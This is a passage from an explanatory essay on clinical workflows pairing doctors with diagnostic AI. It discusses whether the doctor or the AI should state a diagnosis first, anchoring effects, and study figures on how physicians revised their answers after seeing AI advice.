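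Software can avoid this by keeping the doctor's list out of the prompt until the AI has written its own. The doctor would still commit first, and the two lists would be independent when the synthesis compared them. The comparison would still miss any disease absent from both lists, but if the lists agreed, it would not be because the AI had copied the doctor's.

Showing clinicians' opinions to an AI can be harmful, but it can also help. In *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, pooled input from clinicians improved the models' ranking of diagnoses. Pooling may explain why the input helped, because one doctor's mistaken first impression has less influence when the model sees several opinions.

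Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice does not ensure that doctors use good advice afterwards. In the RareLens study, 23 physicians assessed cases from a set of 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without, then saw the system's output. At the first visit, they recognised 36.9% of the patients with a rare disease unaided and 56.9% with RareLens, while RareLens alone recognised 78.4%. With its help, they were still almost as good at recognising who did not have a rare disease. After seeing the first-visit advice, physicians corrected 49.8% of their errors and changed 7.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. The dermatologists who used CORA also answered first, and their rates were similar, at 51% and 4%.

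Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have anchored on their own first answers, so the AI's advice came too late to affect what they looked for. The study did not test this and had no group that saw the AI's output first. If Chen and colleagues are right, having doctors answer first, which protects them from the AI's omissions, also makes it harder for the AI to correct their own omissions.

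Having the doctor go first saves little effort, so a hospital might require it only where an omission would be most dangerous, such as for new chest pain, and let the AI go first for minor complaints. But someone would have to recognise at the outset which complaints are minor, and a patient with a dissection who reports only an ordinary ache could easily be put in the wrong group.
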